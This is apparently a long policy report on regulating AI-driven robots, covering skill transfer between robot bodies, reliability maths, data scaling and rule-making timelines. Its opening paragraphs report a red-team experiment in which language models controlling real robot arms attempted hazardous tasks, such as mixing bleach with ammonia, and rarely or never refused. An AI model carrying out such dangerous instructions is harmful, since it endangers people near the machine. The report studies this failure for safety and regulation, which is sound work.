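A model may also apply its safety training differently when it controls a robot. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports another Robocurve experiment, which gave models controlling a pair of real robot arms hazardous instructions in plain language, such as to mix bleach with ammonia or push a screwdriver into a toaster. GPT-6 Astra never refused. It attempted 97 of 100 such tasks and completed 62% of them. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20% of the time, and only when the instruction was to stab a baby doll.

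According to Robocurve's co-founder, the same models consistently refuse harmful requests in a chat window. The comparison with robots is a little unfair, because a model might reasonably treat stabbing a doll as harmless. That doesn't apply to mixing bleach and ammonia, which produces a toxic gas. Some attempts failed only because the robot was clumsy or its hardware overheated, so better hardware would make these robots more dangerous even if the model stayed the same.

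### Which human concepts models learn from text

Another way to predict a model's weaknesses is to look for gaps in what it has learned from text. Psychologists have long asked people to rate how strongly they connect a word with each sense or with movements of each part of the body. "Thunder" should score high for hearing, and "kick" should score high for the legs. Researchers can give a language model the same instructions and compare its ratings with people's.

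Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compared language models with people on several thousand words. The models came closest to people on features that have little to do with the senses, such as whether a word is pleasant or unpleasant. They were further off on sensory features and furthest off on features involving movement. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual features, which we would expect if a lack of sensory experience was part of the problem. In a commentary on the study, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) see such models as useful for distinguishing what people learn through language from what they learn through their senses and movements.

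*Symbols and grounding in large language models*, a 2023 paper, argues that if nobody can measure a difference between concepts learned with the senses and without them, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for models of the mind. Xu and colleagues did find a difference, and it was largest for movement, which robots need most.

Later work makes the gap look easier to close. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which extra training on some of the human ratings, without any new sensory input, substantially improved a model's performance. Either people's sensory knowledge is easier to pass on in text than the original result suggested, or the model only got better at imitating the ratings.

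These results are also limited evidence about robots, because rating how much "kick" involves the legs is very different from kicking a ball. A robot can look at where its foot is and correct its aim, whatever its model would answer in a questionnaire. Xu's study makes it more plausible that models will have trouble with touch and movement, but a regulator can't use it to predict which tasks a particular robot will fail at.

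### Are the improvements predictable?

The best counterargument is that regulators may not need to predict every ability. Robots get better when the underlying models do, so the general trend might be enough to plan by. The composite score in Anthropic's tests more than tripled between Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview. In a separate project with a robot dog, Anthropic noticed a pattern it had already seen in cybersecurity, in which models first help people do a task, then people help the models, and finally the models can do most of it alone.

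We can try a small forecast with scores from the humanoid test. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra 71.0, a gain of about 25 points in less than three months. GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, gained about 21 over its predecessor. Based only on these two gains, someone might have expected Claude Fable 5.2 to score about 23 points more than Fable 5.1, or 52. It scored 57.5. The guess is fairly close, given that a different company made the Claude models, but one successful guess made after the fact doesn't prove much.

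Forecasting a particular ability is harder. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, but it scored 3% at getting around invisible walls, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6. All nine models scored zero on laundry, so there is no trend to extend, and the scores don't show how close any model came to succeeding.

Testers can get some warning by counting partial progress, such as how often the robot touches or grasps the right object. But these counts can be misleading. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 when controlling the arm directly, yet completed significantly more tasks because it made fewer mistakes and needed fewer adjustments.

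Progress can also surprise people who follow the field closely. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra could specify exact positions for a robot's gripper, whereas earlier general models mostly gave high-level instructions to another model. A Yale PhD student said this had "kind of shocked people", but that Astra wasn't yet very useful. In July, the best model in Anthropic's study completed 5.5% of the arm's tasks with direct control. About two months later, Astra reached the top of RoboDojo. The tasks were different, so we can't say how large the jump was, but anyone planning around the July result would have had little warning.

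Goemans and colleagues are also cautious about forecasting. They think it is most promising for the gains from extra thinking time, which follow fairly regular patterns. They are less hopeful about forecasting the gains from better software around a model, and least hopeful about those from restricted assets, a category in which they include specialised hardware such as robot bodies. A government can use a trend in average scores to judge roughly when to expect more capable robots, but the trend is much less useful for deciding whether a particular robot can safely carry a kettle past a child.

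### A test that could settle it

Researchers could settle much of this by testing several models on several robots and checking whether the results add up. Let s be the success rate of model m on robot r, where "robot" includes the control method. Success rates can't go above 100%, so it is better to work with the log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)). If the model and the robot contribute separately, then

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a_m + b_r

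where a_m depends only on the model and b_r only on the robot.

Suppose model A succeeds 50% of the time on an arm and 20% on a humanoid, while model B succeeds 80% of the time on the arm. The formula then predicts 50% for model B on the humanoid. If model B gets close to 50%, and similar predictions hold for other pairs, tests of the model can largely predict a robot's abilities. If it gets 10%, the combination of model and body matters, and someone has to test it. The changes in the models' ranking in Anthropic's results suggest that the formula will fail fairly often when the control method changes. It might do much better when only the body changes, but nobody has tested that thoroughly.

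To make a convincing case, the researchers would have to publish their predictions before testing a new model on a robot they had kept out of the earlier tests. They would need to change the body and the control method separately to tell which one caused a difference. They would also need many more attempts than most real-robot tests include, because a robot that truly succeeds half the time will get fewer than four or more than six successes out of ten about a third of the time. They should report each task separately, since a good prediction of the average could hide a bad prediction for a task involving knives, and give partial credit on tasks where every model fails.

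Anthropic plans to release the code for its tests, which would make the simulated part of such a study fairly cheap to run. For the part with real robots, model developers and robot manufacturers would need to lend each other their unreleased products.

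## How far skills carry over from one body to another

Regulators would have much less testing to do if skills moved freely between robots, because a skill that worked safely on one body would probably work safely on the next. Roboticists call it "cross-embodiment transfer" when a robot uses a skill learned on a different body. Transfer has improved quickly since 2023, but some parts of a skill transfer much better than others.

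### Why a skill can't simply be copied

When a robot's shoulder turns by 10 degrees, the tip of a half-metre arm moves about 9 centimetres, while the tip of a one-metre arm moves about 17. A program that learned to reach for a cup with the short arm would knock the cup over with the long one.

Engineers can avoid this by giving commands for the gripper instead of the joints, such as "move two centimetres forward". But *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), points out that the same small movement can make one robot press harder than another. The difference hardly matters when a robot pushes a box across a table, but it can make an object slip or leave a plug half inserted.

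Sometimes a skill can carry over to a different body only if the whole approach changes. Ai, Christensen and Su (2026), in *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, give the example of a robot that unfolds a garment by shaking it. A robot that can't move its arms fast enough has to unfold the garment slowly, one step at a time. They call this strategy-level transfer, in which the robot reaches the same goal in a different way. In motion-level transfer, the path of the tool or the pattern of contact stays the same and only the joint movements change. Strategy-level transfer is harder because the controller has to work out what the task is for and which ways of doing it the body can manage.

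### The main methods

One common method is to use the same action format for every robot. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with over a million recordings from 22 types of robot. For their experiments, the researchers converted each action into seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it was open. But the numbers could be positions or speeds, depending on the laboratory, and each robot kept its own coordinate system. The researchers acknowledged that the same seven numbers could therefore produce very different motions on different robots.

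A stricter format can make a large difference. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of four tasks on a robot called ARX. The model had no demonstrations of those tasks on ARX, but it had seen related, though not identical, behaviour on another robot, CobotMagic. With a format that gave each number the same meaning on every robot, the model succeeded in 55% of attempts. Two versions with parts of the format removed succeeded in 7.5% and 12.5%.

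Another method, motion retargeting, converts a recording from one robot into movements for another. Let f_A(q) be the position and orientation of robot A's gripper when its joints are at angles q. To use A's recording on robot B, software looks for joint angles q′ that satisfy

f_B(q′) = f_A(q)

There may be no solution if B's arm is too short. In *Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization for Embodied Manipulation*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) therefore use each recorded position as a training example for every robot that can reach it. For example, with three robots and three skills, recordings of three of the nine robot-skill combinations can help to train the other six. In two simulators, this method improved performance on the combinations that had not been recorded.

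Ji, Polavaram and colleagues (2025), in *OXE-AugE*, also change the images. Their software cuts the robot out of each video frame, fills in the background, and pastes in a simulated robot whose gripper follows the same path. This produced over 4 million recordings, more than three times as many as in the original dataset. Extra training on them raised the success rates of two existing VLAs by 24% to 45% on combinations of arm and gripper that were not in their training data. The researchers assumed that the grippers were similar and that every robot could do the task the same way, so the method covers only motion-level transfer.

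A model may also need to know which body it is controlling. *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of two robot arms, Piper and Piper-X, which have the same cameras and the same number of joint readings but differently arranged joints. Both arms produce inputs in the same format, so the developer has to add a description of the body or rely on the model to infer which arm is connected.

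Ai and colleagues think that hand-designed links between bodies, such as shared action formats, are useful now but will eventually limit robots. For example, a format that describes only the gripper's path doesn't help much with a task that needs the whole body. They would rather train a model on many different bodies and let it learn what those bodies have in common. This applies Sutton's argument about learning and design to robot bodies.

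### From 22 robots to a thousand

O'Neill and colleagues provided the first large test of whether robots benefit from each other's data. They trained two existing models on recordings from nine types of robot arm and ran 3,600 trials on six robots. On five tasks with little data of their own, the smaller model, with 35 million parameters, had an average success rate 50% higher than models trained separately for each task.

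Adding other robots' data could hurt performance on a robot that already had plenty of its own. On Google's robot, it cut the small model's success rate from 92% to 73%, apparently because the model was too small to learn from such varied data. A model with 55 billion parameters scored 91%.

The large model also picked up skills from other robots. The researchers tested Google's robot on skills that appeared in recordings of a different arm, the WidowX, but not in its own. It succeeded 27% of the time when the model had trained only on the Google robot's data, and 76% when the model had trained on data from all the robots. Removing just the WidowX recordings lowered that to 43%, so much of the improvement probably came from that one arm. The team didn't test robots that were new to the model. Ji and colleagues calculate that four types of robot supplied over 85% of the real recordings, so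 the dataset was less varied than it sounds. They add that models trained on such data often need further training for a new robot, even one that closely resembles a robot they trained on.

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) tested bodies that really were new. The study supports Ai and Su's case for variety, though both of them worked on it. The researchers generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, varying their size, the number of knees and how far each joint could bend. They set aside about a fifth for testing and trained a separate controller for each of the others by trial and error. Training these controllers took five days on 160 graphics processors. The researchers then trained a single network to imitate them all.

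To handle different numbers of joints, the network receives a description of each joint and its motor along with the joint's current reading. It combines these into a summary of the whole body, then uses the summary and the descriptions to produce one command per joint.

Training the network on more bodies improved its performance on the unfamiliar robots. For four-legged and six-legged robots, the gains levelled off at around 100 bodies, but for humanoids they continued up to the full set. The researchers also used only about 40 bodies and added more data for each. Four times as much data brought the network close to its best performance, and adding more made almost no difference. So the variety of bodies mattered more than the amount of data from each, at least for walking.

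The finished network also worked on two real robots that it had not trained on, using only a description of each body. Unitree's four-legged Go2 walked over grass, cobblestones and gravel, and it limped steadily when the researchers restricted one of its knees. The company's H1 humanoid also walked, though less well. The training set had included robots with similar structures, and networks trained on one class of body did badly on the others. All the training was on flat ground. The approach would be harder to use for hands, because simulated contact is still unreliable.

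### One model for arms and a humanoid

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) tested transfer between real robots that handle objects. Google DeepMind trained one VLA on data from ALOHA (a pair of arms designed for teleoperation), a pair of Franka arms and Apptronik's Apollo humanoid. It used a training method called Motion Transfer, which is meant to align data from different robots and extract what they have in common. It then tested each robot on tasks that appeared only in another robot's training data.

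Models trained on a single robot's data did poorly on these tasks. The model trained on all three with Motion Transfer did significantly better, and it completed some tasks instead of just making progress on them. The benefit depended on how much data a robot already had. ALOHA had plenty, and other robots' data helped it little without Motion Transfer. The humanoid had the least data and gained the most from the other robots' data, but Motion Transfer helped it less. The researchers suggest that the method may be less effective when bodies are very different.

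In Google's announcement, *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, Parada (2025) wrote that tasks shown only to ALOHA "just work" on the other two robots. That is true of some tasks, but at the time the models controlled only the upper body of Apollo, the humanoid. The test therefore covered moving skills from one pair of arms to another, and Apollo didn't have to keep its balance while walking.

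Google has also made it easier to add a new body. Google DeepMind (2025) trained the first version of its smaller model, Gemini Robotics On-Device, only for ALOHA and then adapted it to the Franka arms and Apollo. The 2026 version, On-Device 2, was built for several bodies from the start and uses Motion Transfer. Google says it can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours with fewer than 200 examples. If each example lasted a minute, a person could record them all in a little over three hours.

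Parada shows On-Device 2 working on three robots, one from Dexmate, one from Trossen and one built to the SO101 design, but gives no success rates for them. Those rates matter because a few hours of work is much less impressive if the robot then succeeds half the time than if it succeeds nearly every time.

### Folding a shirt with unfamiliar arms

The best evidence of strategy-level transfer comes from *π0.7* (2026), which describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Most of the model's laundry-folding data came from a robot with two small, light arms. The researchers tested the model on folding shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are much longer and heavier, and for which they had collected no laundry-folding data.

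People operating the small robot often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the larger UR5e arms, the model used a vertical grasp, which suited them better. In another task, people used one small arm to hold a bag open while the other put a shirt inside. When the model controlled a single UR5e arm, it used the arm's greater reach to pick up the shirt and put it in the bag without holding the bag open.

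A second model helped with the folding by generating "subgoal images", pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. These showed plausible grasps and cloth positions for the new robot, which gave the VLA a visual target.

The researchers compared the VLA with ten people who had an average of 375 hours' experience of remote control but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. The people succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. This is a very good result for the model, but the comparison covers only first attempts at an unfamiliar task, and people would probably improve with practice.

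The model had already trained on recordings of the UR5e doing other tasks. Several of the other results also come from familiar robots doing a task that only another robot had demonstrated. Ai and colleagues want researchers to separate this from transfer to a robot the model has no data on, because recordings of other tasks can show a model how a robot moves and responds. They complain that the label "unseen" gives little indication of how difficult the transfer was.

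Transferred skills are less reliable, even with familiar robots. *π0.7* reports success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data, but between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

### Learning from human hands

If skills can move between robots, they might also move from people to robots, which would help with the shortage of robot data. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested transfer from people to robots by treating a person as one more type of robot.

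The researchers recorded people with cameras on their heads and wrists, and used software to track 17 points on each hand. From these points they calculated the position and orientation of an imaginary gripper, so the human recordings had nearly the same format as the robot ones. They couldn't reliably tell from the video how far a hand was open while it held an object, so the model learned only from the robot recordings when to open and close the gripper.

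The team collected 3 to 5 hours of human video for each of four tasks. Each task included something that appeared only in the human recordings, such as an unfamiliar kitchen or a rule for sorting eggs by colour. They then compared models trained with and without the human video:

| Task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
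| Clearing a table with new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows show the share of successful attempts, and the others show the share of objects or eggs that the robot placed correctly. The robot could already pick up eggs, so it mainly learned from the videos where each egg should go.

The human video didn't help models with little or no earlier training on robots. It helped substantially once a model had trained on many tasks and places, and more still when that training included other types of robot. The more broadly trained models also had more overlap between their internal representations of human and robot recordings, which suggests that these models had learned something common to both.

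Human video could replace some robot data but not all of it. For the egg and dresser tasks, it was nearly as useful as the same amount of data from the target robot. For clearing the table, human data alone produced a score of 25%, compared with 65% for data from the target robot. Data from a different robot arm also fell short on this task, so human data and data from unfamiliar robots seem to have much the same limitations.

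The footage was also much more controlled than ordinary video, so the result doesn't show that a robot could learn as much from YouTube. The people wore special cameras, repeated each task and kept their hands in view. For the tidying tasks, they worked in the same home where the robot would be tested.

### The work left on each robot

Success rates leave out what engineers did to get a robot working. Domae and colleagues use "embodiment gap" for the gap between a shared model and reliable action on a particular robot. To close it, engineers have to connect the model's plans to the robot's skills, match the model's commands to the robot's motors, adjust how hard the robot pushes and grips, and make sure it can stop and recover after a mistake.

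Three of the researchers independently sorted 21 methods or groups of methods by which of these stages contained most of the remaining work, and put none under safety and recovery. Domae and colleagues conclude that safe stopping and recovery are not yet a central aim of research on general robot models, but stress that the empty category doesn't mean the problem is solved.

The count is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because each method could go in only one category. Recovery is the last stage, so a method with unfinished work on motor commands or grip would usually count under one of those instead. The sorting also took considerable judgement. All three researchers agreed on the main remaining work for only 10 of the 21 groups, although most disagreements were between neighbouring stages.

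A separate check by Domae and colleagues supports the conclusion more directly. They looked at what papers on nine groups of methods reported about getting a robot to work. For seven of the nine, they couldn't find figures for how often people had to step in, stop the robot or help it recover. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time without help is much more useful than one that succeeds as often but needs a person to rescue it every few minutes, yet both would get the same score in these papers.

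The survey also explains why skills that involve contact are hard to transfer between robots. A model given the length of every link in an arm still can't predict from that how much a rubber fingertip will slip on a wet plate. Touch sensors can detect the slip, but the same reading may mean something different on another hand, because readings depend on where the sensor is and how it measures pressure.

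Domae and colleagues want researchers to plot a robot's performance against the human effort put into it, such as the number of demonstrations or interventions. On-Device 2's 200 examples would be one point on that curve. With several points, a buyer or regulator could see whether ten examples would have been enough, or whether the robot was still improving after 200.

### What carries over, and why it matters for rules

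The abilities to understand instructions and recognise objects transfer best, since they depend little on the body. For example, a robot can learn from a person which carton the brown eggs belong in. Movements often transfer too, especially between similar arms. *π0.7* shows that a model can sometimes find a new strategy for a different body. There is much less evidence that a robot can learn from another body how hard to grip, how to correct a slip or how to recover from a failure.

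This unevenness is a problem for regulators because a software update could give a robot a new ability before anyone has tested whether the robot can stop safely while using it. For example, an update might teach a heavy arm to load a dishwasher from recordings of a light one. The heavy arm might do the job well but hit much harder when it makes a mistake. Testing the light arm wouldn't reveal this and might not even show how the heavy arm would move, because the model could use a different strategy on each arm.

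One update could also affect many kinds of robot. The Next Web reports that Google is working with Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots, and has more than 100 trusted testers for its robot models. If manufacturers come to rely on a few shared models, a fault or a successful attack could affect their products at about the same time, as the RAND researchers fear. Shared models would also let a developer fix a dangerous fault everywhere without waiting for each manufacturer to write its own repair.

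Companies currently have to record new examples on each new robot, which gives regulators a convenient point at which to step in. The law could require the company that records them to test stopping and recovery before selling the robot. But Google DeepMind has reduced the need for new examples to a few hours of training, and *π0.7* needed no examples of the new task. As that need disappears, rules would have to apply to the update that adds the skill. A regulator could, for instance, allow the update only on types of robot that have already been tested by interrupting them halfway through the skill.

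## How fast robots are improving and what holds them back

How long regulators have to arrange such tests depends partly on how soon robots become good enough to sell in large numbers. Two versions of Google DeepMind's robotics system give a rough idea of the pace. The company released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 and Gemini Robotics 2.5 just over three months later, in November. The newer version is clearly better, but it is hard to say by how much because Google reported different measurements each time.

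### From light bulbs to a car factory

For the July version, Google published success rates on individual tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists many of them:

| Robot and hands | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo with Inspire hands | Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking things up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% |
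| Apollo with SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tying a bin bag | 44% |
| | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| Two Franka arms with grippers | Picking up and placing objects | 74.2% |

The two light-bulb results come from the same robot with the same hands. To unscrew a bulb, the robot only has to turn it until it comes loose, but to screw one in, it has to line up the thread first, and a slightly tilted bulb will jam. People line up the thread largely by feel, so the difference fits Brooks's argument about touch, although poor vision or clumsy fingers could also explain it. The Next Web reports that Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, said at the time that true dexterity was a distant goal.

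In November, Google reported overall gains for version 2.5. According to Infobae, Google tested it on more than 200 laboratory tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than with earlier versions, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

These gains are presumably relative to the old success rates. If so, a task that used to succeed 40% of the time would now succeed 52% to 80% of the time. That is a big improvement for three months, but even at 80% the robot would fail one time in five. A task that already succeeded 92% of the time can't improve by 30%, so the range can't describe tasks like unscrewing a bulb. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page now advertises "human-level dexterity" but gives no success rates.

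The most informative result came from active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, where Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them into trays in the order each vehicle needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. Infobae reports that the robot corrected gaps by itself. The work was sorting, which is easier than the assembly UA.News describes because the robot doesn't have to fit parts together.

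The 96% success rate comes from a pilot of one job, and its meaning depends heavily on what counts as one success. Suppose a tray holds ten brackets. If the rate is per bracket, only about 66% of trays will be completely right. If it is per tray, the robot places about 99.6% of brackets correctly, making about a tenth as many mistakes per bracket.

Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that the models had improved a great deal in a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but if he is right, the result is important because robots often do much worse outside the laboratory.

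Google's rivals use other measures. Physical Intelligence reported that its RECAP training method more than doubled the work done per hour on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. Work per hour is a useful measure for buyers because a robot can improve its success rate just by moving more slowly.

Figure published its targets for a job at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where its humanoids loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. It wanted more than 99% of parts placed correctly in each shift, an 84-second cycle and no human interventions. These targets give an idea of what a factory expects, but they can't show which company has the better robot because the job was different from the one at Mercedes-Benz.

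Google's trend also cannot be extended back to 2025, because *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives "progress scores" instead of success rates. A robot that carries a cup to the shelf and drops it there would earn partial credit but would not count as a success. The progress scores averaged 0.83 on familiar tasks and 0.54 on tests of whether the robot could adapt its movements.

### Why 96% is not enough

A success rate of 96% sounds high, but it falls quickly when a job has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and nobody corrects any errors, the chance of finishing a job with n steps is

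P = pⁿ

If a job has 50 steps and each succeeds independently 96% of the time, a robot would finish only about 13% of its jobs. At 99.9% per step, it would finish about 95%. To make that improvement, engineers have to cut the failure rate of each step from 4% to 0.1%, a factor of 40.

If every new version halved the failure rate, as RECAP roughly did on some tasks, this would take five or six versions. At Google's recent pace of one version every three or four months, that would be about a year and a half to two years. But engineers usually fix the common failures first, and the rare ones that remain have many different causes. UA.News reports that Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult.

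The calculation is too pessimistic for robots that can recover from their mistakes. Let r be the probability that the robot notices a failure while it is still possible to fix it. If the robot gets one more try at each failed step, the success rate per step becomes

p′ = p + (1 − p)rp

If a robot succeeds at each step 96% of the time (p = 0.96) and notices 90% of its failures in time to retry once (r = 0.9), its success rate per step rises to about 99.5% (p′), and its chance of finishing all 50 steps rises from 13% to 76%. If it notices only half of its failures in time, that chance is 35%. Better recovery from failures can therefore help about as much as a much better grip.

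Robots can make mistakes that can't be undone, such as breaking a plate or falling, and mistakes that go unnoticed, such as leaving a plug that looks fully inserted but isn't. Hansen and Xu report that Google's reasoning model, which checks each step, misjudges when an event happens in a video by 0.96 seconds on average. That is accurate enough for noticing a bracket on the floor, but a robot that stops pouring a second late may overfill the cup.

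Trying again also takes time, which a robot on an 84-second cycle may not have, and the new attempt may fail for the same reason. A robot that misjudges where a shiny bracket is will probably misjudge it again unless it changes its viewpoint or grip. Asking a person for help avoids this. Parada describes a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which checks, among other things, whether a robot's reasoning model can tell that a task is impossible and ask for help when it is unsure. However, a robot that often asks for help needs someone nearby, so it saves less labour.

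The simple formula is also misleading when failures cluster. Suppose a robot fails only when sunlight dazzles its cameras, which happens on 4% of days. It would complete every job on the other 96% of days, even if each job had 50 steps. An average success rate doesn't show whether a robot fails in this way or makes random mistakes all the time, although the first problem would be much easier to fix.

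High reliability is also slow to prove. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At one a minute, this takes 50 hours. For a failure that should happen less than once in a million attempts, such as crushing someone's hand, the same method would take almost six years. Testers would have to use many robots at once or find another way to show that the machine is safe, and they might have to start again after a software update.

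### How much more data helps

Developers hope to make robots more reliable by training them on more data. In language models, errors fall in a regular way as training data grows, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for a scaling law for robots in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water, then ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots in places and with objects the robots had not seen before.

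They found that performance roughly followed a power law, which can be written as

E = βN^(−α)

Here E is the gap between the robot's score and a perfect score, N is the number of different environments or objects in the training data, and β and α are numbers the researchers estimate from the results. The larger α is, the faster the gap closes as N grows. If α were 0.5, for example, four times as many environments would halve the gap, whether that meant going from 10 kitchens to 40 or from 1,000 to 4,000.

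Variety mattered far more than the number of demonstrations. Once the researchers had enough demonstrations for each environment or object, adding more made little difference, much as in the study of simulated walking robots. They used this finding to collect data efficiently, and in one afternoon four people gathered enough for robots to succeed about 90% of the time on two tasks in new places with new objects.

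That is encouraging for anyone who wants a robot that works fairly well in many places, but discouraging for anyone who needs near-perfect reliability. If failure rates followed the same formula with α = 0.5, cutting them by a factor of 40 would take 1,600 times as much variety. Nobody has shown that the formula holds over such a range, and the real figure could be higher or lower. But the estimate suggests that developers will also need other methods, such as training robots on their own failures or teaching them to recover.

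Fine tolerances create a similar problem, which is the subject of *The Curse of Precision*. In a simple model, a robot's typical positioning error shrinks with more data in the same way as E, again with α = 0.5. A job with a tolerance of one millimetre would then need 100 times as much data as one with a tolerance of one centimetre. Engineers can sometimes avoid the need for this extra data by changing the hardware, for example with soft fingertips or a hole whose sloping rim guides a peg into place.

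A better starting model can also save a lot of data. Google DeepMind reports how two generations of its smaller model, On-Device, improved on unfamiliar robots as they received more hours of training data per task:

| Robot | Version | Least data | Most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO101 | On-Device 1 | 0% | 6.7% |
| | On-Device 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 1 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| | On-Device 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |

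On the SO101 robot, the old model with the most data only matched the new one's starting level. These figures also qualify Google's claim of adapting to a new robot within hours. The new model learns much faster than the old one, but even with the most data it failed about a quarter of the time on one robot and nearly half the time on the other.

### What the 100,000-year data gap counts

Goldberg's comparison of the data available to language models and to robots is the best-known argument that useful general robots are a long way off. His figure of 100,000 years is easy to check if we treat all of a model's training material as text. Someone who read 240 words a minute without stopping would read about 12.6 trillion words in that time. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, that is about 17 trillion tokens, a realistic amount of training data for a large language model.

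Robot datasets have grown quickly since he made the comparison in 2025. At 8,760 hours to the year, they compare as follows:

| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated dataset Goldberg knew of | about 9,000 | about 1 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | over 100,000 | over 11 |
| Dyna-2 | 1 million | 114 |
| Human video on YouTube, by Goldberg's count | about 300 million | 35,000 |
| Goldberg's figure for a large model | about 900 million | 100,000 |

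Dyna-2's million hours would still have to grow nearly 900-fold to reach Goldberg's figure. That is just under ten doublings, so the gap would close within ten years if datasets doubled every year.

But the amount a robot can learn from an hour of data varies. An hour of reading covers about 19,000 tokens, while an hour of robot data can contain millions of joint readings, most of them nearly identical to the ones just before. From an hour of video of a person's hands, a robot may learn as much about where an egg goes as it would from an hour of robot data, but much less about how to hold it. So the table shows how fast datasets are growing, but not how close robots are to having enough data.

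Robots may also need far less than 100,000 years of data, since a VLA gets much of its knowledge from the web. People need very little practice. A two-year-old who can use a spoon has been awake for only about 9,000 hours, although evolution gave the child a head start. Rao told reporters in July that robots still learn much less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. If researchers found a way for robots to learn more like people, much of the data gap would no longer matter.

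Simulation has arguably already closed the gap for walking. Even at real-time speed, the 200,000 virtual environments used to train Figure's balance layer would together produce 100,000 years of experience in about six months.

AI can now help build simulations. Google's Gemini 4 Argon model generated the simulated scenes for Gemini Robotics 2.5 and helped investigate why tasks failed. UA.News reports that this helped the robots adapt to new tasks and conditions more quickly. Generated scenes can easily supply the variety that Lin and colleagues found so valuable, since a computer can change the lighting or swap the objects as often as needed. They are less helpful for learning how a wet plate slips, because if every scene has the same error in its friction, adding more scenes won't correct it.

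Goldberg proposes using traditional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work, then collecting data while they do it. By his measure, 100,000 robots running around the clock would record 100,000 years of data in one year. Much of that data would be repetitive, because a robot that sorts brackets all year mostly learns about brackets. Still, this approach could make progress speed up suddenly. Companies can't sell many robots until they are good, and they need many robots at work to collect the data that would make them good. A company that got past this point could improve its robots much faster than its earlier record suggested.

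### Breadth or accuracy

The shortage of data is easing, and robots can attempt many more kinds of task than they could a year ago, but their accuracy has not kept up. According to UA.News, Parada said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a wide range of tasks. The 96% Mercedes-Benz result came from one job after extra training, so the same robot should not be expected to match it in an unfamiliar kitchen. Google DeepMind also lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints among the known weaknesses of On-Device 2.

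Touch remains a problem because hardly anyone has recorded it, which is much the same reason as in Goldberg's argument. Gemini Robotics 2.5 can tie a ribbon, which counts against the strongest doubts that robots can handle soft objects. But one successful bow is weak evidence that cameras can largely make up for missing touch. Showing that would take a high success rate with many ribbons and knots.

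Robots are getting faster, but slowness still limits their value. A speed gain of 20% to 30% is modest for a machine that pauses over movements people make without thinking, and running the largest models in the cloud adds delay. The delay matters most near people. Infobae reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 completed tasks safely 43% more often than before when people were close by, thanks to a method that checks the robot's reasoning as it works. That relative gain is large, but a regulator would also need to know how often the robot still failed.

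Robots with these strengths and weaknesses should spread first in repetitive jobs where mistakes do little harm and someone is nearby to correct them, such as sorting brackets. Looking after a frail person at home is close to the opposite. Regulators who want early warning of robots moving from factories into homes could therefore ask companies how many times a person has to step in per hour of work. Robots could take on many new tasks years before they need help rarely enough to work alone.

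## How long robot rules take to make and what is already in place

Some rule-makers can act well within a few years, while others would need much longer. In July 2026, the United States barred new models of foreign-made robots from its market one day after security officials called for it. Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but no treaty on them has taken effect.

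The table lists the main measures and two older ones for comparison. The time runs from the first formal public step, such as a published proposal or the approval of a standards project, to the date the measure applies or should apply.

| Measure | First formal step | In force or due | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US listing of foreign-made robots | 27 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 1 day |
| Chinese export licences for legged robots | 30 November 2026 | 29 December 2026 | 29 days |
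| US import investigation into robots | September 2025 | no tariff yet | over a year |
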